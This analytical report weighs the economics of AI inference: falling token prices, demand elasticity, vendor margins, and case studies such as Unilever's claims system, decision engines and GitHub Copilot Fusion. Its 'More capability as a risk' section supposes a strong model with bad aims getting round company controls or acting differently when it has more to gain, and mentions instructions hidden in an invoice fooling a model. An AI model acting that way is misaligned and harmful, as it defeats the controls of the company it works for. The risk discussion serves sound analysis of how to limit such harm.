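The figures do limit how much the computing for serving customers could have cost. Even if Anthropic had used all its computing in the second quarter to serve customers, 52 per cent of revenue would have been left to cover other direct costs. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for that quarter. This looks too low unless other direct costs were large, because some of the computing must have gone into research. The same calculation leaves 42 per cent for the third quarter,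 when Anthropic was relying heavily on expensive short-term capacity.

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter by Palazzolo, gives a far higher figure in its headline. If this is a gross margin for the first half of 2026, the direct costs of serving customers were at most 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost 55 cents per dollar in that period, so no more than about 27 per cent of that spending could have gone to paying customers' requests. This is possible for a company that trains frontier models. An 85% gross margin would be higher than that of Microsoft's office business, and would leave heavy research spending as the main reason Anthropic makes little or no profit.

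The difference between 44 and 85 per cent matters a great deal to Nadella's argument. At 44 per cent, Anthropic would resemble the consultancies and other service businesses to which investors compared AI companies in 2020. At 85 per cent, selling tokens would be much like selling cloud software, and the high cost of AI would be mostly a fixed cost of development. Inference would still be a marginal cost for Anthropic's customers, who pay the full price of each token, but much of that price would go towards research and profit, and competition could reduce that portion.

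OpenAI's accounts for 2025 raise the same difficulty. Cape Fear Advisors gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for each dollar earned, for a loss of $20.92 billion. The costs include research, staff and marketing as well as inference, so OpenAI could have lost that much even if it made a profit on every request.

Companies that build software on these models have a more direct reason to economise, because they pay the supplier's margin as well as its costs. They can switch to an open-weight model and pay only for running it. Sacra says that open-weight models give coding companies more control over inference costs, and gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose Composer 2.5 model is built on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A company that switches still has to pay for chips, and it can match a large supplier's cost per token only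 if it has enough customers to fill the batches.

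## Whether falling token prices outrun rising token use

AI can get cheaper by one measure while companies' AI bills grow, because "the cost of AI" can mean three different things. It can mean the price per token of the newest model, the lowest price of a model that can do a given job, or the bill for a finished task, which depends on the model a company chooses and how many tokens it uses.

Suppose the hypothetical company pays 10 cents to settle an expense claim. Over two years, the price of the AI ability it needs falls a hundredfold, as Altman's rate implies, while the newest model costs as much as the last one did. Meanwhile, the company replaces its simple program with an agent that also reads the travel policy, looks up the employee's past claims and writes to the employee about missing receipts.

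| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model, per million tokens | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cheapest model that can do the original job, per million tokens | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| Tokens used per claim | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Bill per claim | $0.10 | $1.00 |

The original job would now cost a tenth of a cent. The company pays $1 because the agent runs on the newest model and uses ten times as many tokens. Whether that is a good purchase depends on what the extra work is worth.

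### The price of the newest models

Flagship model prices have no steady trend. The investor Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, charts what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charged for text generated by their flagship models between March 2023 and July 2026. Most of these prices were rising, and the price of Google's Gemini flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

Over a longer period, the top price has fallen somewhat. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023, by an Epoch AI average that counts three tokens read for every token written. On the same basis, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 lists at $20.

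People can easily confuse the price of the newest model with the price of a fixed level of ability. In *Three Observations*, quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But in Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens, a fifth of GPT-4's price. Altman was probably thinking of the smaller GPT-4o mini, which cost 26 cents, a 144-fold drop from GPT-4.

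### Measuring the fall at fixed ability

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a score that an earlier model had reached, then identified each later model that matched or beat it at a lower price than any earlier model that had done so. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices to get a yearly rate of decline.

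These are the prices for matching GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

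The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

The range is so wide partly because each estimate uses few prices. In the table, the price fell 115-fold in the six months to May 2024 and then barely moved for seven months, so the result depends heavily on the start and end dates. Estimates also vary with the period they cover. The price of matching GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test fell from $60 in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, about tenfold a year. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell from $6 to 18 cents in less than eight months, a rate of more than 250-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the fastest declines all started after January 2024, and that leaving out earlier models raised the median decline to 200-fold a year.

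The scores are also noisy. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33 per cent, just enough to match GPT-4. Epoch AI's results on these questions differed from another organisation's results for the same models by an average of 2.9 percentage points, so another run could have removed Haiku from the series. The standard was also low, since each question has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25 per cent.

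Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write many more tokens, so the price per token is a poor guide to what an answer costs. In a later example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost of reaching that score fell by about two-thirds in eight months, even though each token had become roughly three times as expensive.

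The newest study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, avoids this problem by measuring the cost per question. It estimates that, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8 per cent of its starting level in a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

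Their main example shows a larger price drop than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. According to Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 a question, a drop of about 725-fold. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen 47-fold in 18 months.

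Other estimates fall on both sides of Roodman's. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses measured costs per task and finds that in August 2026 a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. In February, Epoch AI put the yearly fall "very roughly" at five- to tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. If the claims company's costs fell at rates in this range, its 10 cents would drop to between about a third of a cent and 3 cents after a year.

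Business costs may not follow benchmark costs, however. Exam questions are short and have known answers, whereas an agent may have to work through a company's records for an hour. Epoch AI's February article says that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also suggests that models below a certain size can't be good general-purpose agents, no matter how well they're trained. If so, the fall in costs would slow for agents before it slowed for exam questions.

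How long prices keep falling also depends on why they are falling. A fall driven mainly by competition would end sooner than one driven by technology, because sellers would run out of profit margin to cut. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition replaced technology as the main cause in May 2024. Over three years, a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal sellers to five. Epoch AI's 2025 study, however, found no clear evidence that lower profit margins explained falling prices.

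### Who gets the lower price

A buyer gets the full benefit of this fall in price only by switching each time a cheaper model catches up. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses customer data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It found that the price of GPT-4-level ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, staying close to $1 per million tokens read and moving between about $2 and $4 per million written.

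Sellers rarely cut the price of a model that they alone controlled. Most such models kept their launch price throughout, and the next version often cost about the same. A company that stayed with one supplier therefore got a better model for about the same price per token. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but they accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Customers may distrust them, or the benchmarks may not measure something that customers care about.

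Customers spent much of the saving on better models. In January 2025, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.30 on a combined benchmark index; by December, it came from one that scored 0.44. A later version of the study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. In passages reproduced in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, it compares this shift to better models with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while the machines became far more capable.

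In mid-2025, most companies were not yet choosing a model for each task. In the Azure data for that period, about half of the firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put more than 90 per cent of their use through a single model. Buying from several suppliers has since become common. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on transactions at more than 70,000 businesses, found that 52 per cent of those using Anthropic or OpenAI used both. These businesses may still give different suppliers' models to different staff without comparing their costs for the same task.

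### How use responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price of tokens falls by 80 per cent and use grows tenfold, spending doubles, because the customer buys ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price (0.2 × 10 = 2).

If the elasticity is constant at ε and the new price is a fraction p of the old one, use is multiplied by p to the power of −ε and spending by p to the power of 1 − ε. For an 80 per cent price cut, this gives:

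| Elasticity | Use is multiplied by | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.4 | −52% |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | none |
| 1.11 | 6.0 | +19% |
| 1.43 | 10.0 | +100% |

The Jevons paradox that Nadella mentions requires a price elasticity of demand above one. Suppliers and their investors also depend on this, because with an elasticity below one, each price cut shrinks the industry's revenue. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, presents cheaper tokens as a threat to the case for investing in AI.

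The elasticity is hard to estimate because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Demirer and colleagues got an elasticity of 0.55 when they compared all sellers of open-weight models on the same day, which is probably too low for that reason. They then compared companies selling access to the same model, whose prices can differ, and the estimate rose to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also removes lasting differences between sellers, such as reliability.

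This estimate is not precise enough to show whether spending would rise. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.68 to 1.54. Within that range, an 80 per cent price cut could lower total spending by as much as 40 per cent or raise it by nearly 140 per cent. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a second analysis of OpenRouter data, by whoisnnamdi, put the elasticity at almost exactly one and found that prices explain only 18 per cent of the variation in token volumes within a given model.

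Both estimates probably overstate how much the whole market responds to price. Suppose a seller cuts its price by 1 per cent and its volume rises by 1.1 per cent, but most of the new business comes from rivals offering the same model. Total use then rises by much less than 1.1 per cent. OpenRouter's software can also send requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so some of the measured response doesn't involve a decision by any customer. For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues concluded that cheaper tokens were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

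They left open the possibility that use responds more to prices over several years. A company may redesign its claims process after two years of falling prices, but not because one seller cut its price. Some of their other evidence fits this. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that wasn't among the most capable, use of the leading rival models didn't drop noticeably. Total use grew along with use of the new model, so Google seems to have attracted work that customers weren't previously giving to any model on OpenRouter.

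Averages also hide big differences between kinds of work. When a model can settle expense claims more cheaply, employees don't submit more of them, so the elasticity for that job is close to zero and the bill falls almost in line with the price. Growth in token use has to come from work that companies previously left undone, such as checking every purchase, or from giving the model more to do on each claim.

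### Volumes and budgets

OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, who also cite a figure of 100 trillion for Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry in the second quarter alone. Judging by revenue, use seems to have kept growing fast in 2026. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from usage charges, took in about 47 per cent more in the third quarter than in the second. Unless its customers moved to much more expensive models, they must have used many more tokens.

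Suppliers are also spending more on computing, even though they get more tokens from each chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rising from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These figures include training, so spending on inference alone could be growing faster or slower.

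For customers, the best budget figures come from the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank. Firms reported spending an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, about 50 per cent more. Scaled up to all private firms in the United States, the 2026 figure is roughly $280 billion. If firms spent all of this money on inference and kept using models of the same ability, a 13-fold price fall would let them buy about 20 times as much inference as the year before. However, the spending figures may include many other AI costs.

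In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar gives a narrower estimate of $110 billion for spending on generative AI outside China in the year to June 2026. His estimate and the Atlanta Fed's figure cover different countries and purchases, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

At $75 an hour, $2,068 pays for less than 28 hours of an employee's time. Huang's target of $250,000 for a highly paid engineer is about 120 times that $2,068. On average, AI is still a small expense next to wages, and the businesses that worried about their bills in 2026 were probably spending well above the average or had seen their spending grow much faster than planned. Software development is one example. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring", even though OpenAI doesn't pay another AI developer's profit margin.

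A company can exceed its budget even if token prices don't rise, because it knows the price of a token in advance but not how many tokens its staff and agents will use. Suppose the claims company budgets $100,000 for a million claims at 10 cents each, then introduces the $1-per-claim agent in January. If claims arrive evenly through the year, the money will run out in the first week of February.

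A spending cap would protect the budget, but if the agent used up the money on taxi receipts in January, it couldn't handle an expensive and doubtful claim in March. The company would do better to set a limit for each kind of claim, based on what a correct settlement is worth. This is Nadella's approach, and it is useful even to a company that expects prices to keep falling, because they may not fall in time to help this year's budget.

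### Whether inference becomes negligible

For work that stays the same, the evidence favours the view that inference will become a trivial cost. At Roodman's rate, settling a claim would cost less than 1 cent after one year and about 0.06 cents after two, which is less than the conventional program's server time costs. Even at half that yearly rate, the cost would be about a quarter of a cent after two years.

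The prediction has been less accurate for total spending. Customers have responded to lower prices by buying better models and doing more work, and the average price on OpenRouter stayed flat in 2025 while the price of a given ability fell sharply. The short-run elasticity estimates don't explain the growth in spending well, since they suggest that spending should stay about the same or drop as prices fall. Much of the growth probably came from new users and from tasks that earlier models couldn't do at any price.

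Figures for inference as a share of software companies' revenue over several years would help settle whether falling token prices outrun rising token use. Microsoft doesn't publish this share, but its office business had a gross margin of 82 per cent in the year to June 2026, so inference took less than 18 per cent of that business's revenue.

The share of revenue that software companies spend on inference could rise or fall. Suppose a company spends 10 per cent of its revenue on inference, its revenue grows by 20 per cent a year, and the cost of a given amount of AI work falls 13-fold a year. After two years, inference will take about 1 per cent of revenue if the amount of AI work customers use grows fivefold a year, and about 16 per cent if it grows twentyfold a year.

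The other figure needed is the cost per task at constant quality, measured on real business work. Each year, a company could use its eval to find the lowest cost of settling 95 per cent of the same past claims correctly, including checking the answers and correcting mistakes. It should also record what it pays per claim. If the lowest cost falls sharply but what the company pays doesn't, it is either getting more from each claim or paying for ability it doesn't need.

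## How much a stronger model adds on ordinary business tasks

A company pays for ability it doesn't need when its present model already gets nearly everything right. If that model succeeds with probability p, and V and L are again the value of a success and the loss from a failure, even a perfect replacement could add no more than

(1 − p)(V + L)

per task. For a claims model that is right 99 per cent of the time, with V + L at $10, this comes to 10 cents. The company can turn down any model that costs over 10 cents more per claim without testing it.

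This limit makes Nadella's remark that "tasks are getting saturated" more precise. A task is saturated for a company when the limit is smaller than the extra price of a stronger model. That depends on the stakes as well as on accuracy. If V + L is $10,000, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time still leaves up to $100 to gain on each claim, so a stronger model could be worth a few dollars more.

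Nadella's examples are a claims system at Unilever, decision engines, and GitHub Copilot Fusion, a coding tool that combines several models. Only the Unilever system is directly relevant to saturation.

### Unilever's trade claims

Unilever, which makes food, soap and other household goods, built its trade claims system with Microsoft's help. In its industry, a trade claim is usually a retailer's request for money the manufacturer promised for a promotion, and somebody has to check it against the contract and sales records. According to Nadella, the team started with a frontier model, built a benchmark, and collected claims data and traces. It then optimised open-weight models until they performed comparably to the frontier model on that benchmark, "at a fraction of the cost".

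The result is plausible because Unilever's model only has to apply one company's rules to one kind of document, while a general model has to handle anything a user might ask. But Nadella doesn't name the models or say how many claims the benchmark contains, how many each model got right, or what a claim costs to process. He also leaves out the fixed cost of tuning. If a similar project cost $200,000 and saved 9 cents a claim, the company would break even after about 2.2 million claims.

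Even with those figures, equal scores on one benchmark would be weak evidence that two models handle rare cases equally well. If a type of dispute occurs in one claim in 1,000, a benchmark of 500 claims has a 61 per cent chance of containing none, although a company with a million claims a year will get about 1,000 of them. A model that makes no serious errors on the 500 claims could still have a true serious error rate as high as 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 errors a year at that company.

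A plain score also counts every mistake equally. Two models might each get 20 of the 500 claims wrong. If one makes its mistakes on $40 claims and the other on $4,000 claims, the first model's mistakes affect $800 in claims and the second's affect $80,000.

Conditions also change. A retailer may introduce a new form, or Unilever may change how it runs promotions. A model tuned on past decisions might keep applying the old rules, and it would still score well on a benchmark of past claims. Retailers might also learn which doubtful claims get through and submit more of them.

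A company can guard against some of this by running a sample of new claims through both models and asking a person to settle the disagreements. If it samples 1,000 claims a month at 40 cents each and the models disagree on 30, which cost $5 each to review, the check costs $550 a month. It won't catch mistakes that both models make.

### Decision engines

A program gives a decision engine a description of the situation, a question and a fixed list of answers, and the engine returns a probability for each answer. When a customer complains of being charged twice, the engine might give 94 per cent to billing, 4 per cent to technical support and 2 per cent to account management. It reads the request in a single pass, which avoids the expense of writing an answer token by token.

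Microsoft launched an engine called Microsoft-Decision-1 in October and a second version in November. It charges $0.042 per million tokens read for the new version and nothing for the answer (Microsoft, 2026). That is about a hundredth of Anthropic's price for reading with Opus 5.5. Microsoft notes that an agent can make hundreds of small decisions in one workflow. At 2,000 tokens each, 300 decisions would cost 2.5 cents with the new version. Reading the same number of tokens with Opus 5.5 would cost $2.40 at list price, before any charge for its answers.

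Most of the evidence on quality comes from Microsoft. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move*, describes a trial in which Xbox researchers used the engine to sort more than 10,000 pieces of feedback into set categories. Microsoft said the results were competitive with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at one two-hundredth of the cost. The account gives neither model's accuracy nor the cost in dollars. If GPT-6 Sol had cost half a cent per comment, sorting 10,000 comments would have cost $50. Even a 200-fold saving would then have been trivial for a one-off job, though it would matter to a company that sorts millions of messages a week.

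The ranking of Microsoft's decision engine depends on who ran the test. Jaloza (2026), in the announcement *Microsoft-Decision-1*, said it outperformed both large language models and other decision models. It had the highest average accuracy across 36 benchmarks that Microsoft chose, at 83.5 per cent. Jev, the TypeSafe AI model that started the category, was just behind at 82.3 per cent. A Korean forum post, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), gives these figures alongside those of JevBench, an independent leaderboard that ranked Microsoft's engine seventh of 14 a day after its release. Microsoft's engine scored 70.8 on JevBench, and Jev scored 77.1.

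At 83.5 per cent accuracy, the engine gets about one question in six wrong. Some of the benchmark questions are surely harder than sorting complaints, but a company can't assume that a task is saturated because it has a fixed list of answers. The engine is most useful if its probabilities show which answers to trust. If a person can check a claim for $5 and a wrong settlement costs $100, the company should have a person check any claim where the engine's probability is below 95 per cent. If the engine reports 96 per cent on claims where it is right only 85 per cent of the time, none of those claims would be checked, and errors would cost the company $15 per claim on average.

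Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has a score for decision engines that takes this into account. If p is the probability the engine gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Two engines that are each right on 80 questions out of 100 can get different scores, depending on how confident they say they are. One that always reports complete certainty scores 80, while one that reports 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong scores 89. Artificial Analysis also checks whether an engine's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or the question is reworded, which a company would want to know before letting it approve payments.

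Microsoft similarly advises customers to test the engine and its confidence thresholds on their own examples. A company needs this testing to find out where the engine fails, even when the engine is extremely cheap to run.

### GitHub Copilot Fusion

Copilot Fusion handles each programming request in one of three ways. It can give the task to one model. It can let a cheaper model try first and pass the task to a stronger one if the result fails a quality check. Or it can have one model write the code, a model from a different family criticise it, and the first model revise it once. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes the same three patterns in a September research preview that appears to have been an early version of Copilot Fusion.

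GitHub compared HydraFusion with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three sets of coding tasks. On TerminalBench 2.1, HydraFusion solved 4.9 percentage points more of the tasks and cost 67 per cent less. On a benchmark made from real Copilot sessions, it performed about as well and cost 65 per cent less. On DeepSWE, whose tasks require changes across large collections of code, it solved 1.5 points fewer and cost 36 per cent less. GitHub had tuned the system on these three benchmarks and published the results of its best configuration, so the results probably make HydraFusion look better than it is. Still, the saving was much smaller on the most demanding tasks, as one would expect if strong models add more there.

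Independent results followed in October. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) gives scores and costs from the company's Coding Agent Index, which averages three benchmarks:

| Coding agent | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion | about 60 | $5.59 |
| Devin Fusion, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 62 | $8.00 |
| Claude Code, with Opus 5.5 | about 62 | $11.42 |

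Claude Code was off the frontier in this test because Devin Fusion, a rival combination from Cognition, did about as well for less money. Of the other two, the more expensive one cost $2.41 more per task and scored two points higher. If the score is roughly the share of tasks an agent gets right, each extra success cost about $120. That would be worth paying if fixing a failed task took a $75-an-hour programmer more than about 1.6 hours.

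Copilot Fusion seems to have saved money mainly by using fewer tokens, and much less by sending work to cheaper models. It used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code. Dividing cost by tokens gives around 78 cents per million for Fusion and 79 cents for Claude Code. The mix of reading, writing and reused text could hide some of the effect of cheaper models, but the figures fit Nadella's remark that the gain comes from the whole system and not from any single model.

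In November, GitHub (2026) added more models to Fusion. *GitHub's Copilot Fusion Tops Coding-Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December Fusion ranked first among 17 agents on a new version of the index. It scored 60, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 59 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 58, each running in its maker's own coding tool (凤凰网, *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%*, 2026). Fusion cost $4.13 per task. The 67 per cent saving that Nadella announced is relative to Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, which cost $12.61 per task.

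A one-point lead is small. The Artificial Analysis index has three equally weighted groups: 66 terminal tasks, 132 software engineering tasks and 124 technical questions. A model that solved two more terminal tasks on every attempt would gain a point. The costs are based on list prices per token, whereas many programmers pay a subscription, but the threefold difference in cost is still much more certain than the ranking of the top three.

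Fusion is weak evidence for saturation, though, because the models it chooses from include Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both among the strongest available. Without any strong models, it might score much lower. It does show that a company can get top results without using the most expensive model for every step. In October, Fusion scored 51 on FrontierCode, the software engineering tasks, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 56.

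### Cheaper models at the same score

Artificial Analysis published other comparisons in November that can be plotted on a cost-and-result frontier. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it found that Neon scored about as well on coding as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. If Neon also cost half as much as Opus 5.5 in the December test, it would have cost about $6, while Fusion cost less and scored slightly higher.

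Among the cheaper models, Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which covers coding, science and general knowledge as well as office work. Artificial Analysis reported that Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task, so Haiku was off the cost-to-outcome frontier for the average task on that index. Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost about 50 times as much as Ember, and Fable 5.2 scored 65.

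Suppose Ember costs 1 cent for some task, Wonder costs 50 cents, and Wonder's success rate is eight points higher, the same as its lead on the index. Wonder would then be worth using if V + L were above about $6, which is less than the cost of five minutes of a $75-an-hour worker's time. Paying 50 times as much can therefore be worthwhile for a task that somebody would have to redo after a mistake.

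The gap between models also depends on the difficulty of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) made its Intelligence Index harder by adding new benchmarks and dropping some questions that models had largely mastered. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. A company whose work resembled the old test could have switched to an open-weight model and lost little, but it would lose four times as much if its work is more like the new test.

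### Do routers beat simple rules?

Researchers were combining cheap and expensive models well before Copilot Fusion. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tried models in order of price and stopped when a small scoring model rated an answer as reliable. On three sets of short texts and questions, this matched the best single model at 59 to 98 per cent lower cost. *RouteLLM* (Ong and colleagues, 2024) trained a router on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and in some tests cut the cost by more than half without losing quality.

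Larger comparisons in 2026 were less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (Li et al., 2026) compared routing methods using more than 400,000 results from 33 models on 21 datasets. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu et al., 2026) discusses one simple method that performs well. It finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

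Routing is difficult because a router has to predict a model's mistakes before the model makes them. A router can learn that one model is better at law and another at mathematics, but it is much harder to predict when a generally weaker model will be right about a particular contract. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers score only a few points above the best single model. Someone who could see all the answers before choosing would score roughly 20 points higher than the best router.

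Probably no router could close all of that 20-point gap. If ten models all guess at a question with four possible answers, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one guesses right. Choosing the best model after seeing the results counts that lucky guess as a success, but no router could have predicted which model would make it.

These studies mainly test whether a router can get more answers right than the best single model. A company that routes to save money has an easier aim, since it only needs to find the tasks on which a cheap model is good enough. Even so, the results suggest starting with a simple rule, such as sending every claim above $5,000 to the strongest model, and paying for a more complex router only if it beats that rule on the company's own eval. They also give little reason to route among a very large number of models. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable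 advantage* (2026) describes a router that chooses from 44 models, but Li and colleagues found that making the pool much larger brought limited gains.

Copilot Fusion avoids some of the difficulty by checking a model's finished work, which is easier with code than with contracts or claims.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects come from fields such as game development, architecture, animation and data analysis. For each project, the agent receives the client's brief and the same files the freelancer had. Human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200.

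In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore completed about twice as many projects as either of the other two, which were also among the best models in the world. Little of that difference appears on the coding index, where Fable 5.2 scored two points lower than Copilot Fusion.

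The length of the work probably explains much of it, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. If a project has 20 parts that all have to be right, a model that gets each part right 92.5 per cent of the time completes 21 per cent of such projects, while one that gets each part right 95.7 per cent of the time completes 41 per cent. The stronger model therefore nearly doubles the success rate for a company that needs the whole project, but it adds only about three percentage points for a company that only ever needs one part, which may not be worth the price.

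*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) compares such models by cost per correct answer, as in the claims example. It also includes the cost of paying a human expert, since a company has no use for a model that costs more per correct answer than a person does. Small models were cheapest per correct answer for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that needed a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex mathematics, despite their higher price. Having a model vote on or revise its own answers rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost, which is a reason for Copilot Fusion to use its critic selectively.

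The measure assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer for free. For a freelance project, checking can easily cost more than the tokens. The table uses rounded success rates from the Remote Labor Index, but the $5 and $20 token costs are invented, and so is the assumption that checking each result takes an hour at $75:

| | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Cost per success, no checking | Cost per success, with checking |
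|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 21% | $5 | $24 | $381 |
| Stronger model | 41% | $20 | $49 | $232 |
| Freelancer | 100% | $200 | $200 | $275 |

The weaker model looks like the better buy until the cost of checking is included. It then costs more than the freelancer, while the stronger model costs less, because every failure wastes an hour of the checker's time. This calculation assumes that a model that fails can try again with the same chance of success, which is doubtful if it lacks a necessary skill. But the stronger model is still cheaper if the company tries a model once and hires the freelancer when it fails. The average cost is then $257 with the stronger model and $297 with the weaker one.

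This is good evidence for Huang's side of the argument, at least for work of this kind. The index is a limited guide to office work because many of its projects involve design, video or 3D models, and the agent can't ask the client what the brief means. The difference between AI models might be smaller in an accounts department, or larger if its jobs depend on long chains of records.

### More capability as a risk

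Nadella warns in an aside about insider risk, which is another reason to avoid an unnecessarily strong model for routine work. A strong model with bad aims could find ways around a company's controls that a weak one would miss. Accounting for this risk in the rule for choosing between models means adding the expected damage to the stronger model's price.

Even a tiny chance of serious damage can outweigh the benefit of using a stronger model on easy tasks. Suppose the stronger model has an extra one-in-a-million chance per task of causing $1 million of damage. That adds $1 to the expected cost of every task. On an easy claim, where the stronger model does no better than the weak one, no gain offsets that dollar. On a $200 project where the stronger model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, the expected gain is $40, so the extra dollar makes little difference.

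However, no company could measure such a probability with an ordinary eval. Even three million runs without an incident would only show that the rate was probably below one in a million, and a model might behave differently when it had more to gain. Nadella offers no estimate, so his remark is most useful when two models do a job equally well, because possible misconduct is then one more reason to choose the less capable one.

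How much harm a model can do probably depends more on its permissions than on its capability. A decision engine that can only answer "pay", "reject" or "refer" can approve a bad claim, but it can't copy the customer database. A weaker model with access to the company's bank account could do far more harm, and it might be easier to fool with instructions hidden in an invoice. In GitHub's HydraFusion, the model that criticises the code has no tools and cannot change the files. A company that needs a very strong model for difficult work can also limit its access, though an agent finishing a whole project needs more access than one settling a claim.

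### Bounded and open-ended work

Nadella's claim is most convincing for work with a short list of possible answers, many similar cases and a cheap way to find mistakes. Sorting complaints fits this description, and most trade claims probably do too. A company can measure how often its present model succeeds, see how little a better model could add, and stop paying for more capability. The published evidence is still weaker than Nadella's confidence suggests, since Unilever's results come without figures and the most favourable tests of decision engines are Microsoft's own.

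The claim is wrong at present for open-ended work. When a task has many parts and a person has to inspect the result, a stronger model can double the number of usable results, and its price may be small compared with the time wasted on failures. Programming falls in between. Much of it is open-ended, but running the code catches many mistakes cheaply, so a system such as Copilot Fusion can save money on the easier steps and keep a strong model for the harder ones.

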